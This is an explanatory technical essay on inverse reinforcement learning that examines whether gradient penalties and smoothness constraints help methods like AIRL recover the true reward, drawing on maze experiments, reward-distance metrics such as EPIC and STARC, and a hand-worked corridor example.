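# Gradient penalties and smoothness in learned reward functions: when they help inverse reinforcement learning recover the true objective

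## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what it means for that reward to be smooth

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to be pursuing it. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes down a reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL is useful because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples, and notes that even putting a peg in a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function.

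Many IRL methods also push the learned reward to be smooth, so that it changes only gradually as its inputs change. They usually do this by penalising the reward's gradient. The penalty may make training easier without bringing the learned reward closer to the true reward, which is the one the demonstrator was optimising. The experimenter knows the true reward, but the learner does not.

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

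The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step an agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and lands in a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend on the environment's dynamics. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is

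$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step $t = 2$ contributes 0.81.

An IRL algorithm infers $r$ from sampled trajectories, but many rewards fit the same trajectories. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrator's behaviour. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) takes this case as its starting point, though the regularisation in its title applies to the policy, not to the smoothness of the reward. Doubling a reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. And two rewards may disagree about states the demonstrator never visited, where no demonstration can show which reward is correct.

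Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and set

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that no other additive change does so under all dynamics. Suppose an agent walks from a start through a door to a goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a true reward of 1 for entering the goal, and a potential of 0.5 at the door and 0 elsewhere:

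- True reward: 0, then 1. The return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.
- Shaped reward: $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, then $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The return is $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$.

The shaped reward is nearly flat where the true reward jumps. So two rewards with the same optimal policies can differ greatly in smoothness, and choosing the smoother one can mean choosing the wrong one.

Even if the policies agree, the difference matters once the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward stored per state and action has a shaping term that depends on the old dynamics. In the example, the learner may have stored a reward of 0.45 for moving right at the start. If someone then bricks up the door, the agent still earns 0.45 for moving right, even though it stays in place. Repeating this forever gives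 a discounted return of $0.45/(1-0.9) = 4.5$, which is more than the agent can earn by taking any other route to the goal.

### From maximum entropy to AIRL

Maximum causal entropy IRL reduces the ambiguity by modelling the demonstrator as slightly random. It assumes that the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability over several actions. Gleave and Toyer derive the resulting policy:

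$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)\big) = \exp A^{\text{soft}}(s,a).$$

Here $Q^{\text{soft}}$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V^{\text{soft}}$ is the value of the state (both include the entropy bonus), and their difference $A^{\text{soft}}$ is the advantage of the action. Every action has nonzero probability, so an occasional mistake does not rule a reward out. A constant reward now predicts a demonstrator who acts uniformly at random, which purposeful behaviour contradicts. Scaling up the reward makes the predicted policy less random. Shaping, however, leaves $A^{\text{soft}}$ unchanged, so that ambiguity remains.

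Solving for this policy again after every change to the reward is expensive. Adversarial methods avoid the cost by training a policy and a discriminator in alternation, the discriminator being a classifier that separates demonstrated behaviour from the learner's own. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to maximise

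$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log(1 - D)],$$

where the first expectation runs over state-action pairs from the learner's policy $\pi$ and the second over pairs from the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. They train $\pi$ to lower the cost $\log D$. (Their $D$ is high for the learner. AIRL, below, has it the other way round.) In the ideal case this brings together the discounted frequencies with which learner and demonstrator visit each state-action pair. The product is a policy. Once it matches the demonstrator perfectly, the best possible $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, as Fu and colleagues observe, and a constant is useless as a reward. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) declines for this reason to count GAIL fully as IRL.

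Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced, builds the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \text{where } f(s,a,s') = g(s) - h(s) + \gamma h(s').$$

The policy trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. At perfect imitation $D$ is again one half, which now requires $\exp f = \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ equals the demonstrator's soft advantage. $f$ therefore retains the information that GAIL's discriminator loses. But an advantage is a shaped reward, tied to the training dynamics, so $f$ is split into $g$, which is meant to hold the reward, and $h$, which is meant to absorb the shaping. When this works, $g(s)$ equals the true reward plus a constant, $h(s)$ equals the value function plus a constant, and the experimenter keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

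Gleave and Toyer's version of the theorem requires that the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, $\gamma$ is above zero, and training reaches the global optimum, which AIRL does not guarantee. The dynamics must also be "decomposable". Two states are linked if some single state can lead to either of them, and the dynamics are decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Their counterexample is a grid coloured like a checkerboard on which every move goes to a neighbouring cell. All successors of a white cell are black and all successors of a black cell are white, so no link joins the two colours. Adding a "stay" action makes the dynamics decomposable.

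On the grid without that action, if we raise both $h$ and $g$ by 1 on the black cells and lower $g$ by $\gamma$ on the white ones, $f$ stays the same on every possible move. No amount of data can then separate this chequered $g$ from the true reward. A penalty on the steepness of $g$ would count against the chequered version, provided the true reward is smooth, so this is one way smoothing could help.

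It is unclear how often real problems meet the condition; Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot simulations or Atari games do. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) propose replacing it with a condition on the matrix $P$ of state-to-state transition probabilities under the optimal policy. They argue that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant when $P - I$ has rank one less than the number of states. They use random matrix theory to suggest that this holds with high probability in large environments, and attribute reported failures of AIRL to variance in the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. The checkerboard gives reason to doubt that the rank condition is enough, because a policy that can get from any cell to any other satisfies it there, yet the chequered error remains.

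### What a smoothness penalty constrains

The Lipschitz constant of a function $u$ is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|u(x) - u(y)|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

A smaller Lipschitz constant $L$ means a smoother reward. A reward that climbs from 0 to 1 over ten centimetres has a constant of at least 10 per metre. For a differentiable function on all of space, $L$ equals the largest norm its gradient reaches, so penalising gradients can substitute for limiting $L$. The gradient is taken with respect to the inputs (positions, velocities, perhaps actions), not the network's weights, so changing the inputs' units changes the penalty.

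The penalties come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pit an image generator against a discriminator. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, needs a discriminator with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in order to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data. Its first version clamped the network's weights; *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) put a gradient penalty in their place. Writing $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty and $k$ for a target slope, usually 1, the common forms are:

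- two-sided: $\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\|\nabla u(x)\| - k)^2\big]$
- one-sided: $\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0, \|\nabla u(x)\| - k)^2\big]$
- zero-centred: $\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla u(x)\|^2\big]$

They treat gentle slopes quite differently, as the charge at a single sampled point shows (with $\lambda = k = 1$):

| Gradient norm | Two-sided | One-sided | Zero-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
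| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The two-sided penalty discourages flat functions. If the true reward is zero nearly everywhere and positive only at a goal, the penalty pushes the learned reward to slope where the true reward is flat. The review *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) repeats the original justification for the target of 1, which is that the optimal discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN has a gradient of norm 1, but no similar result holds for the reward behind someone's behaviour.

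There is little evidence on which form trains best, and most of it comes from image generation. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* reports that the two-sided form did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (2021) cites later experiments in which the one-sided form was more stable and less sensitive to $\lambda$, but notes that many practitioners use the two-sided form by default. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) reports that the zero-centred form, with gradients sampled at the data points, has also done well, and adds that the theory of why gradient penalties help is still lacking.

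All three are averages over sampled points, so none of them bounds the Lipschitz constant. If one point in a thousand has slope 11 and the rest have slope 1, the two-sided penalty is only $10^2/1000 = 0.1$. A steep region between the sampled points adds nothing to the penalty. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) criticises the original penalty for leaving large parts of the space unexamined.

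The choice of where to sample is therefore part of the method. The original scheme draws points on straight lines between real and generated data, while a variant called DRAGAN samples around the real data, as *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) describes. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) tried five sampling schemes with a zero-centred penalty and argues that a broad class of them gives similar results. That finding is about generated images and may not carry over to IRL, where a line from a demonstrated state to a learner's state may run through a wall, and the midpoint of two transitions may not be a possible transition.

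Spectral normalisation constrains the network's weights directly. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $W/\sigma(W)$, where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most it can stretch any vector. If the activation functions between layers have slope at most 1, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then at most about 1, even in states nobody has visited. Unless the designer rescales the inputs or the output, two states 0.1 apart cannot differ in reward by more than about 0.1, even if one is safe and the other is not.

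AIRL also requires choosing whether to constrain $D$, $f$, $g$ or $h$, and the formulas above imply that the effects differ.

A penalty on $D$ restrains the reward the least. The gradient is $\nabla D = D(1-D)\,\nabla(f - \log \pi)$, and the factor $D(1-D)$ is at most 1/4. If $\log \pi$ is flat and $D = 0.99$, the factor is about 0.01, so a slope of 100 in $f$ becomes a slope of about 1 in $D$. At perfect imitation $D$ is constant, so a zero-centred penalty on it vanishes however steep $f$ is.

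A penalty on $f$ acts on the reward and the shaping together. The gradient with respect to $s$ is $\nabla g(s) - \nabla h(s)$, so steep slopes in $g$ and $h$ can cancel. The gradient with respect to $s'$ is $\gamma \nabla h(s')$. A hard limit $K$ on the slope of $f$ everywhere would cap the slope of $h$ at $K/\gamma$ and that of $g$ at $K + K/\gamma$, which is about $2K$ when $\gamma$ is near 1, but an average penalty gives a weaker guarantee.

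Penalising $g$ alone constrains the function that a new policy will later train on, and leaves $h$ free to be as steep as the value function requires. Penalising $h$ can introduce shaping into the recovered reward. For example, two points on either side of a thin wall are close in coordinates but far apart in travel time, so the value function jumps between them. If $h$ cannot follow the jump, $g$ may take up part of the difference.

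### Measuring closeness to the true reward

An IRL experiment can succeed in three separate ways. The policy trained alongside the reward may score well, a new policy trained on the finished reward may score well, and the learned reward may resemble the true one.

The simplest way to check whether a learned reward resembles the true one is to plot both over a small state space. Fu and colleagues did this for random environments with 16 states, after shifting the rewards to a common mean. A state-only $g$ matched the true reward, while a state-action version learned a shaped reward. Plots are hard to make in high dimensions, and they can mislead because equivalent rewards may look very different. Squared error can mislead too. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it rank all policies identically despite a huge squared error between them,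 while a tiny reward and its negative rank policies in opposite order with almost no error. This sensitivity to scale matters particularly for smoothing, because a gradient penalty tends to shrink the reward's scale.

The retraining test freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, often in a changed environment, and scores that policy with the true reward. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −41.4 for one trained on a state-action AIRL reward.

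This test takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may come from the retraining rather than the reward. A bad reward can also pass. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, so the reward passes the test, but if A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

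Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards directly. It first removes shaping by converting each reward $R$ to

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws. Any potential added to $R$ cancels out of this expression. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. The result ignores scale, shift and shaping, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) groups together as the changes that preserve the optimal policy. A small distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, so long as the chosen transitions cover those the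 agent will meet.

EPIC distance can depend heavily on the choice of transitions. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near a rarely visited spot, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Broad coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

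STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances between rewards that uses the environment's dynamics. It removes shaping and any difference between rewards that averages out over the possible next states, then normalises for scale. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks such guarantees for their measure of loss. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated with loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are rougher in continuous environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped version was near 0.9, when the true distance is zero, although the candidate rewards were still ranked correctly.

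The imitation score remains the easiest number to report, but it is not one of these measures. GAIL's theory shows why a good score is not evidence that the true reward was recovered, since the discriminator is uninformative exactly when imitation is perfect. With AIRL, too, a policy can score well in practice while its learned reward fails to train a new one. In a task where a point mass must get round a wall, Gleave and colleagues found that the policy trained together with a state-only AIRL reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained on the same AIRL reward in the same maze scored −27.3. They suggest that the reward was reasonable on the transitions taken by the policy trained with it, and wrong on those a new policy takes early in training. Fu and colleagues had reported a much better retraining result in a similar maze, −8.82 against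 −8.45 for the true reward. The disagreement has no settled explanation, though one candidate is the training variance that Zhang and colleagues blame.

A method that imitates better can be worse at recovering the reward. On the ordinary ant, Fu and colleagues' state-only AIRL scored lower at imitation than the state-action version (1089.3 against 1238.6), but its reward was the one that got the disabled ant to move.

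## Two mazes: where smoother rewards looked more like the true one

An early test of smoothing used the point-mass maze in which AIRL's retraining scores vary so much between papers. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) trained AIRL there with a gradient penalty, with their own regulariser (a bottleneck), with both, and with neither, then repeated the comparison in a harder maze. They report that smoothing produced rewards that transferred better to a changed maze and looked more like the true reward. They tested transfer by retraining, but judged the resemblance by eye.

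### The information bottleneck

If the discriminator can tell every demonstrated state from every state the learner visits, it scores all the learner's states near zero, and a decent attempt gets hardly more reward than a hopeless one. Peng and colleagues' bottleneck is meant to prevent this by limiting how much information about the input can reach the discriminator's output.

They begin by adding noise inside the network. An encoder turns each input $x$ into a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and draws a sample $z$ from it. The rest of the discriminator receives only $z$. Noise alone is a weak obstacle, because the encoder can learn to shrink it, or to place the means so far apart that it no longer matters. So they also impose a limit $I_c$:

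$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \sigma(x)^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big)\Big] \le I_c.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its average over an equal mixture of demonstrated and learner's samples is an upper bound on the mutual information between $x$ and $z$, which measures how much $z$ reveals about $x$. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, so limiting this average to less than one bit rules out a perfect discriminator.

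A one-dimensional case shows how strict this is. The divergence is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, or just $\mu^2/2$ if $\sigma = 1$. With $I_c = 0.5$, the encoder can put demonstrated states at $+1$ and the learner's at $-1$. Noise of standard deviation 1 makes the two groups overlap, and the best possible classifier, which goes by the sign of $z$, is right 84% of the time. Its output is $D(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-2z})$, which is 0.88 at one mean and 0.12 at the other. With $I_c = 0.05$ the means can be only 0.32 either side of zero, and accuracy falls to 62%. (If the encoder also adjusts $\sigma$, it can reach about 90% under the looser limit, but gains almost nothing under the tighter one.)

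The limit enters the training loss as $\beta\,(\mathrm{KL} - I_c)$, where KL stands for the average above and the multiplier $\beta$ adapts after each update:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \alpha\,(\mathrm{KL} - I_c)\big).$$

If the average divergence is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, $\beta$ rises by $0.3\alpha$, which strengthens the penalty on information. When the divergence drops below the limit, $\beta$ falls. Peng and colleagues found that adjusting $\beta$ this way worked better in their motion-imitation experiments than any fixed value they tried. Small fixed values gave the same results as ordinary GAIL, while large ones sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

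The bottleneck softens the decision boundary because it penalizes extreme encodings. The penalty at $\mu = 1$ is four times the penalty at $\mu = 0.5$, which isn't worth incurring if the input could plausibly belong to either class. Ambiguous inputs therefore end up near zero, and the score changes gradually between the learner's region and the demonstrator's. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a discriminator trained on two Gaussian clouds, whose boundary becomes more gradual as they tighten $I_c$.

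This is only a tendency, and it does not bound the Lipschitz constant. If the two groups of states sit on either side of a narrow gap, the encoder can jump from $-1$ to $+1$ across it, and the penalty on each side is still only 0.5. Peng and colleagues prove that the gradient reaching an image generator cannot vanish if a limit is applied to each input separately. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning receives only scores from the discriminator, not gradients, so the theorem applies only loosely to imitation.

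In the AIRL version, $g$ and $h$ each have their own noisy encoder, so the bottleneck restricts the shaping term as well as the reward.

### The gradient penalty they used

The penalty comes from Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. It is zero-centred, and it samples gradients only at the real data, which here means the expert's states:

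$$\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{expert}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big].$$

The argument for it is about stability. Mescheder and colleagues analyse the smallest GAN they can, in which all the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. While the generator's number is away from zero, the line tilts to push it back, and the tilt keeps growing. It is steepest just as the number arrives, so the number overshoots, and the two go round in a cycle for ever. Close to the equilibrium the eigenvalues of the training dynamics are

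$$-\frac{w}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{w^2}{4} - c^2},$$

where $c$ depends on the loss function. Without a penalty they are purely imaginary, which is the endless cycle. Any positive $w$ makes their real part negative, and for small enough learning rates the cycle spirals in to the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues extend this to a local convergence result for more general GANs.

None of this depends on what the expert's reward looks like, and in the mazes the penalty counts slightly against the true reward. The true reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, so it has slope 1 everywhere except at the goal, while the penalty is smallest for a function that is flat along the expert's route. If the penalty acted directly on the reward, the true reward would add $w/2$ to the loss. Peng and colleagues set $w = 0.1$ in the first maze and $w = 0.01$ in the second, so this would be 0.05 and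 0.005. Both are small compared with the loss of about 1.39 for a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere.

They write the penalty only once, for a generic discriminator output, and don't say whether the AIRL runs differentiated $D$ or the much less restrained $f$. They also tried penalising gradients at the learner's samples as well as the expert's, but this performed worse.

### The two mazes

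The C-maze is the one Fu and colleagues introduced, with a single wall between start and goal. The S-maze is larger and has two. In both, a point mass starts near the bottom and has to reach a fixed target at the top. It controls its acceleration in two dimensions, and it observes its position but not its velocity. With $d_t$ for the distance to the goal and $a_t$ for the action, the paper gives the true reward as

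$$r_t = -d_t - 10^{-3}\,\|a_t\|^2.$$

AIRL's guarantee assumes a reward that depends only on the state, and the small action cost violates that assumption. Episodes last 100 steps, and the score is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

Peng and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and saved 107 trajectories from each of its last five versions. Each method learned a reward from these trajectories in the original maze. The researchers then froze that reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch in a left-right mirror image of the maze, where an agent that had only memorised the expert's route would run into a wall. They scored the new policies with the true reward and repeated everything five times.

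The two maze experiments used different settings as well as different walls. For the S-maze, Peng and colleagues used a tenth of the penalty weight and a tenth of the information limit (0.05 instead of 0.5), and they let the agent push harder. They also retrained with batches five times as large. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two columns below.

| Method that supplied the reward | C-maze | S-maze |
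|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL with noisy encoder, no limit ($\beta = 0$) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL with bottleneck and penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
| Expert that gave the demonstrations | −5.1 | 153.2 |

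The figures are means and standard deviations over the five runs. The last row is the demonstrator's own score, not that of a policy retrained on the true reward in the mirrored maze, so it is a reference point that a policy could exceed.

### What smoothing did to the returns

In the C-maze, the penalty alone closed about 60% of the gap between plain AIRL and the expert, and adding the bottleneck brought no further improvement. The gain in the mean is uncertain because plain AIRL varied so much from run to run. With five runs each, the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. The fall in the spread, from 7.8 to 0.4, is much more striking. It suggests that the penalty mainly prevented bad runs, which fits Peng and colleagues' remark that plain AIRL "would sometimes overfit" in this maze.

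In the S-maze, AIRL failed with or without the penalty, and Peng and colleagues say that training was too unstable to produce a meaningful reward. The bottleneck got some runs to work. Adding the penalty to the bottleneck doubled the mean return, a difference of nearly five standard errors, and cut the standard deviation from 38.7 to 5.6. They report only one penalty weight for this maze, $w = 0.01$, and a stronger penalty might have done better without the bottleneck.

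It is less clear that the information limit caused the improvement. The $\beta = 0$ control keeps the noisy encoder and removes the limit. Scores dropped in both mazes, which suggests to Peng and colleagues that noise alone does not explain the improvement. The C-maze result supports this, since the score without the limit was −25.5, worse than plain AIRL. In the S-maze the score fell from 74.0 to 62.3, about half a standard error, which is no evidence of a difference. Nearly all of the rise from −0.2 came with the encoder, which adds a layer to the network as well as noise.

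The experiments did not include a run with the encoder and the gradient penalty but no information limit. That run would have shown whether the best result in the S-maze requires the limit, or only a noisy discriminator with the penalty.

The GAIL results are a reason not to credit smoothness in general. The same bottleneck that helped AIRL in the C-maze lowered GAIL's score from −24.6 to −65.6. GAIL's discriminator is not built to hold a reusable reward, so there may be little in it worth smoothing.

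Results from other groups also make it hard to say how much room there was for smoothing to help. With the wall moved, unsmoothed state-only AIRL nearly matched the true reward's score in Fu and colleagues' experiments but fell 16 short of it in Gleave and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues' plain AIRL fell about 10 short of their expert. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the variation between implementations of plain AIRL is larger than the benefit of the penalty. The penalty may have made up for a weakness in one implementation that was absent from Fu and colleagues' version.

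Peng and colleagues also do not tabulate how well the policies trained alongside each reward did in the original mazes. The S-maze failures could therefore mean that AIRL never learned to imitate the expert there, or that it imitated well but learned a bad reward. Their remark about instability suggests that it never learned to imitate. If so, smoothing helped in the S-maze largely by making training work.

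Their motion-imitation experiments have the opposite gap, since they measure only imitation. A simulated humanoid learned each skill from one motion-capture clip and was scored on its average joint-angle error, in radians. For a dance, the error was 1.31 with GAIL, 0.80 with the penalty, 0.40 with the bottleneck and 0.15 with both. On a backflip, however, adding the penalty to the bottleneck raised the error from 0.36 to 0.46, though this was within the spread over three runs. *AMP* (2021), a later character-animation system from the same lead author, keeps the penalty on the demonstration samples but has no bottleneck. The paper describes the penalty as crucial for stable training. The discriminator in *AMP* rewards natural-looking movement, and a programmer adds a hand-written reward for the task.

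### How the claim of resemblance stands

Peng and colleagues plotted the rewards learned in each maze. They write that the bottleneck tends to recover smoother rewards "that match the ground truth reward more closely than the baselines", and that the gradient penalty strengthens this effect, with or without the bottleneck. In the S-maze, combining the bottleneck and the penalty gave a reward that rises gradually towards the goal.

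They did not compute a distance between the learned rewards and the true one. Standard measures came later, including EPIC, which ignores shaping and scale and dates from 2020. When Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to this type of maze, using transitions from random behaviour, they measured a distance of 0.572 between state-only AIRL's reward and the true one. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 once shaping is removed. A reward fitted directly to samples of the true one had a distance of 0.036. Plain AIRL therefore had much room for improvement, but they did not test a version with a gradient penalty, so their results don't show whether one helps.

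*BC-IRL* (2023) offers some independent support for what the plots are supposed to show. It compares learned rewards in another two-dimensional navigation task. AIRL's reward was high on the demonstrations and low elsewhere, so an agent that strays from the demonstrated routes gets little guidance. Smoothing ought to reduce this kind of overfitting, because a smooth reward cannot drop off sharply beside the path. But the method proposed in *BC-IRL* learned a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal by adjusting the reward until a policy trained on it reproduced the demonstrations. A gradient penalty is therefore not the only way to get a reward that looks like distance to the goal.

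The larger difficulty is that the true reward in the C-maze was already smooth. If $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the goal, moving the agent by one unit changes $-d_t$ by at most one unit, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The reward also doesn't depend on the walls, so it still makes sense after the maze is mirrored. The jumps at the walls belong in the value function, so the experiment suits a method biased toward a smooth $g$. A smooth discriminator can also come to resemble minus the distance to the goal because the expert's trajectories end there, whatever reward the expert was pursuing. To separate learning the reward from starting with the right bias, Peng and colleagues would have needed a second expert with an abrupt reward, such as one given only inside a small target area.

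Even the true reward is uncertain for the S-maze. Under the stated formula, neither term can be positive, so no policy can score above zero, yet the expert scored 153.2. The failed runs don't fit the formula either, because a return of −0.2 over 100 steps would mean that the agent spent almost the whole episode on the goal. The paper describes the S-maze as a larger variant of the same environment and does not report a different reward. A constant added at every step would explain the numbers and leave the reward as smooth as before. A large bonus for reaching the goal would also allow positive returns, but the true reward would then have a jump, and a smoother learned reward would not necessarily be closer to it.

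Mazes with abrupt rewards are easy to build. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses small grid mazes in which only three goal cells carry a reward. Its algorithm tries to learn transferable rewards by choosing which mazes to watch the expert in, and it often picks mazes with every goal walled off. If the rest of such a maze is open, the expert moves uniformly at random, which shows that the reward is constant over all the cells it can reach. The algorithm infers this flatness from the expert's behaviour, whereas a gradient penalty assumes it and would also favour flattening the jump in reward at the goals.

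## A corridor with a goal and a ledge, worked by hand

The expert in the mazes pursued a reward that was already smooth. A corridor is small enough to work out by hand, so we can change the true reward and see when a smooth learned reward is still correct. The numbers below are our own calculations, not results from a published experiment. An agent can move along a line or stand still. In one version the demonstrator wants to reach a goal, and in the other it wants to stay off a ledge.

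### Demonstrations at a single point

Xiao, Herman and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, connect smooth rewards to the Wasserstein distance. They look for the reward under which the expert outscores the learner by the widest margin, and allow only rewards with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. By a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, that margin equals the Wasserstein distance between the places the expert visits, $\rho_E$, and the places the learner visits, $\rho_\pi$:

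$$W_1(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\,[d(x,y)] = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f] \Big).$$

The middle expression is the smallest average distance that the learner's probability must move to match the expert's, where $d(x,y)$ is the distance from $x$ to $y$. The function $f$ on the right is the critic, which Wasserstein imitation learning uses as the reward.

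Suppose all the expert's data sit at one point, the goal $g$. All of the learner's probability must then move to $g$, so $W_1$ is the learner's average distance from $g$. The function $f(x) = -d(x,g)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and averages 0 for the expert and minus the average distance for the learner. The margin between them equals $W_1$, the largest margin any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can achieve, so $f$ is an optimal critic. If the learner spends half its time at distance 3 and half at distance 5, the margin is 4.

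Apart from a tiny action cost, minus the distance to the goal is the stated true reward in the mazes. An expert who cares about every metre and an expert who cares only about arriving would both lead to this critic if their data were at the goal. The maze experiments used AIRL, whose discriminator is not a Wasserstein critic, so duality explains why a smooth reward would tend towards minus distance but does not predict its exact shape.

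Real demonstrations include the walk to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an expert who walks for 4 steps and then waits at the goal spends 96% of their discounted time there. After a walk of 50 steps the share is 61%, so a single point at the goal is a poor approximation of the demonstration.

### Demonstrations along a path

When the data cover a whole path, the critic depends on the learner as well as the expert. Take positions 0 to 4 with the goal at 4, and an expert who spends equal time at each position before the episode ends. If the learner stays at 0, the optimal critic is $f(x) = x$, which rises towards the goal. If the learner rushes to the goal and waits there, the optimal critic is $f(x) = -x$, which rewards going back. The distance is 2 in both cases. The critic rewards moving from positions the learner visits more than the expert does to positions it visits less, so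 its slope can point away from what the expert wanted.

Once the learner matches the expert, the distance is zero and every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is optimal, including a constant function. Xiao and colleagues write that their reward stays valid after training, whereas GAIL's becomes constant. Their plots on a simulated humanoid show a smoother reward than GAIL's, but the theory does not imply that the final critic will resemble the true reward. That critic depends on the path training took. A target at a single point avoids this problem, because a learner that starts elsewhere can never match it.

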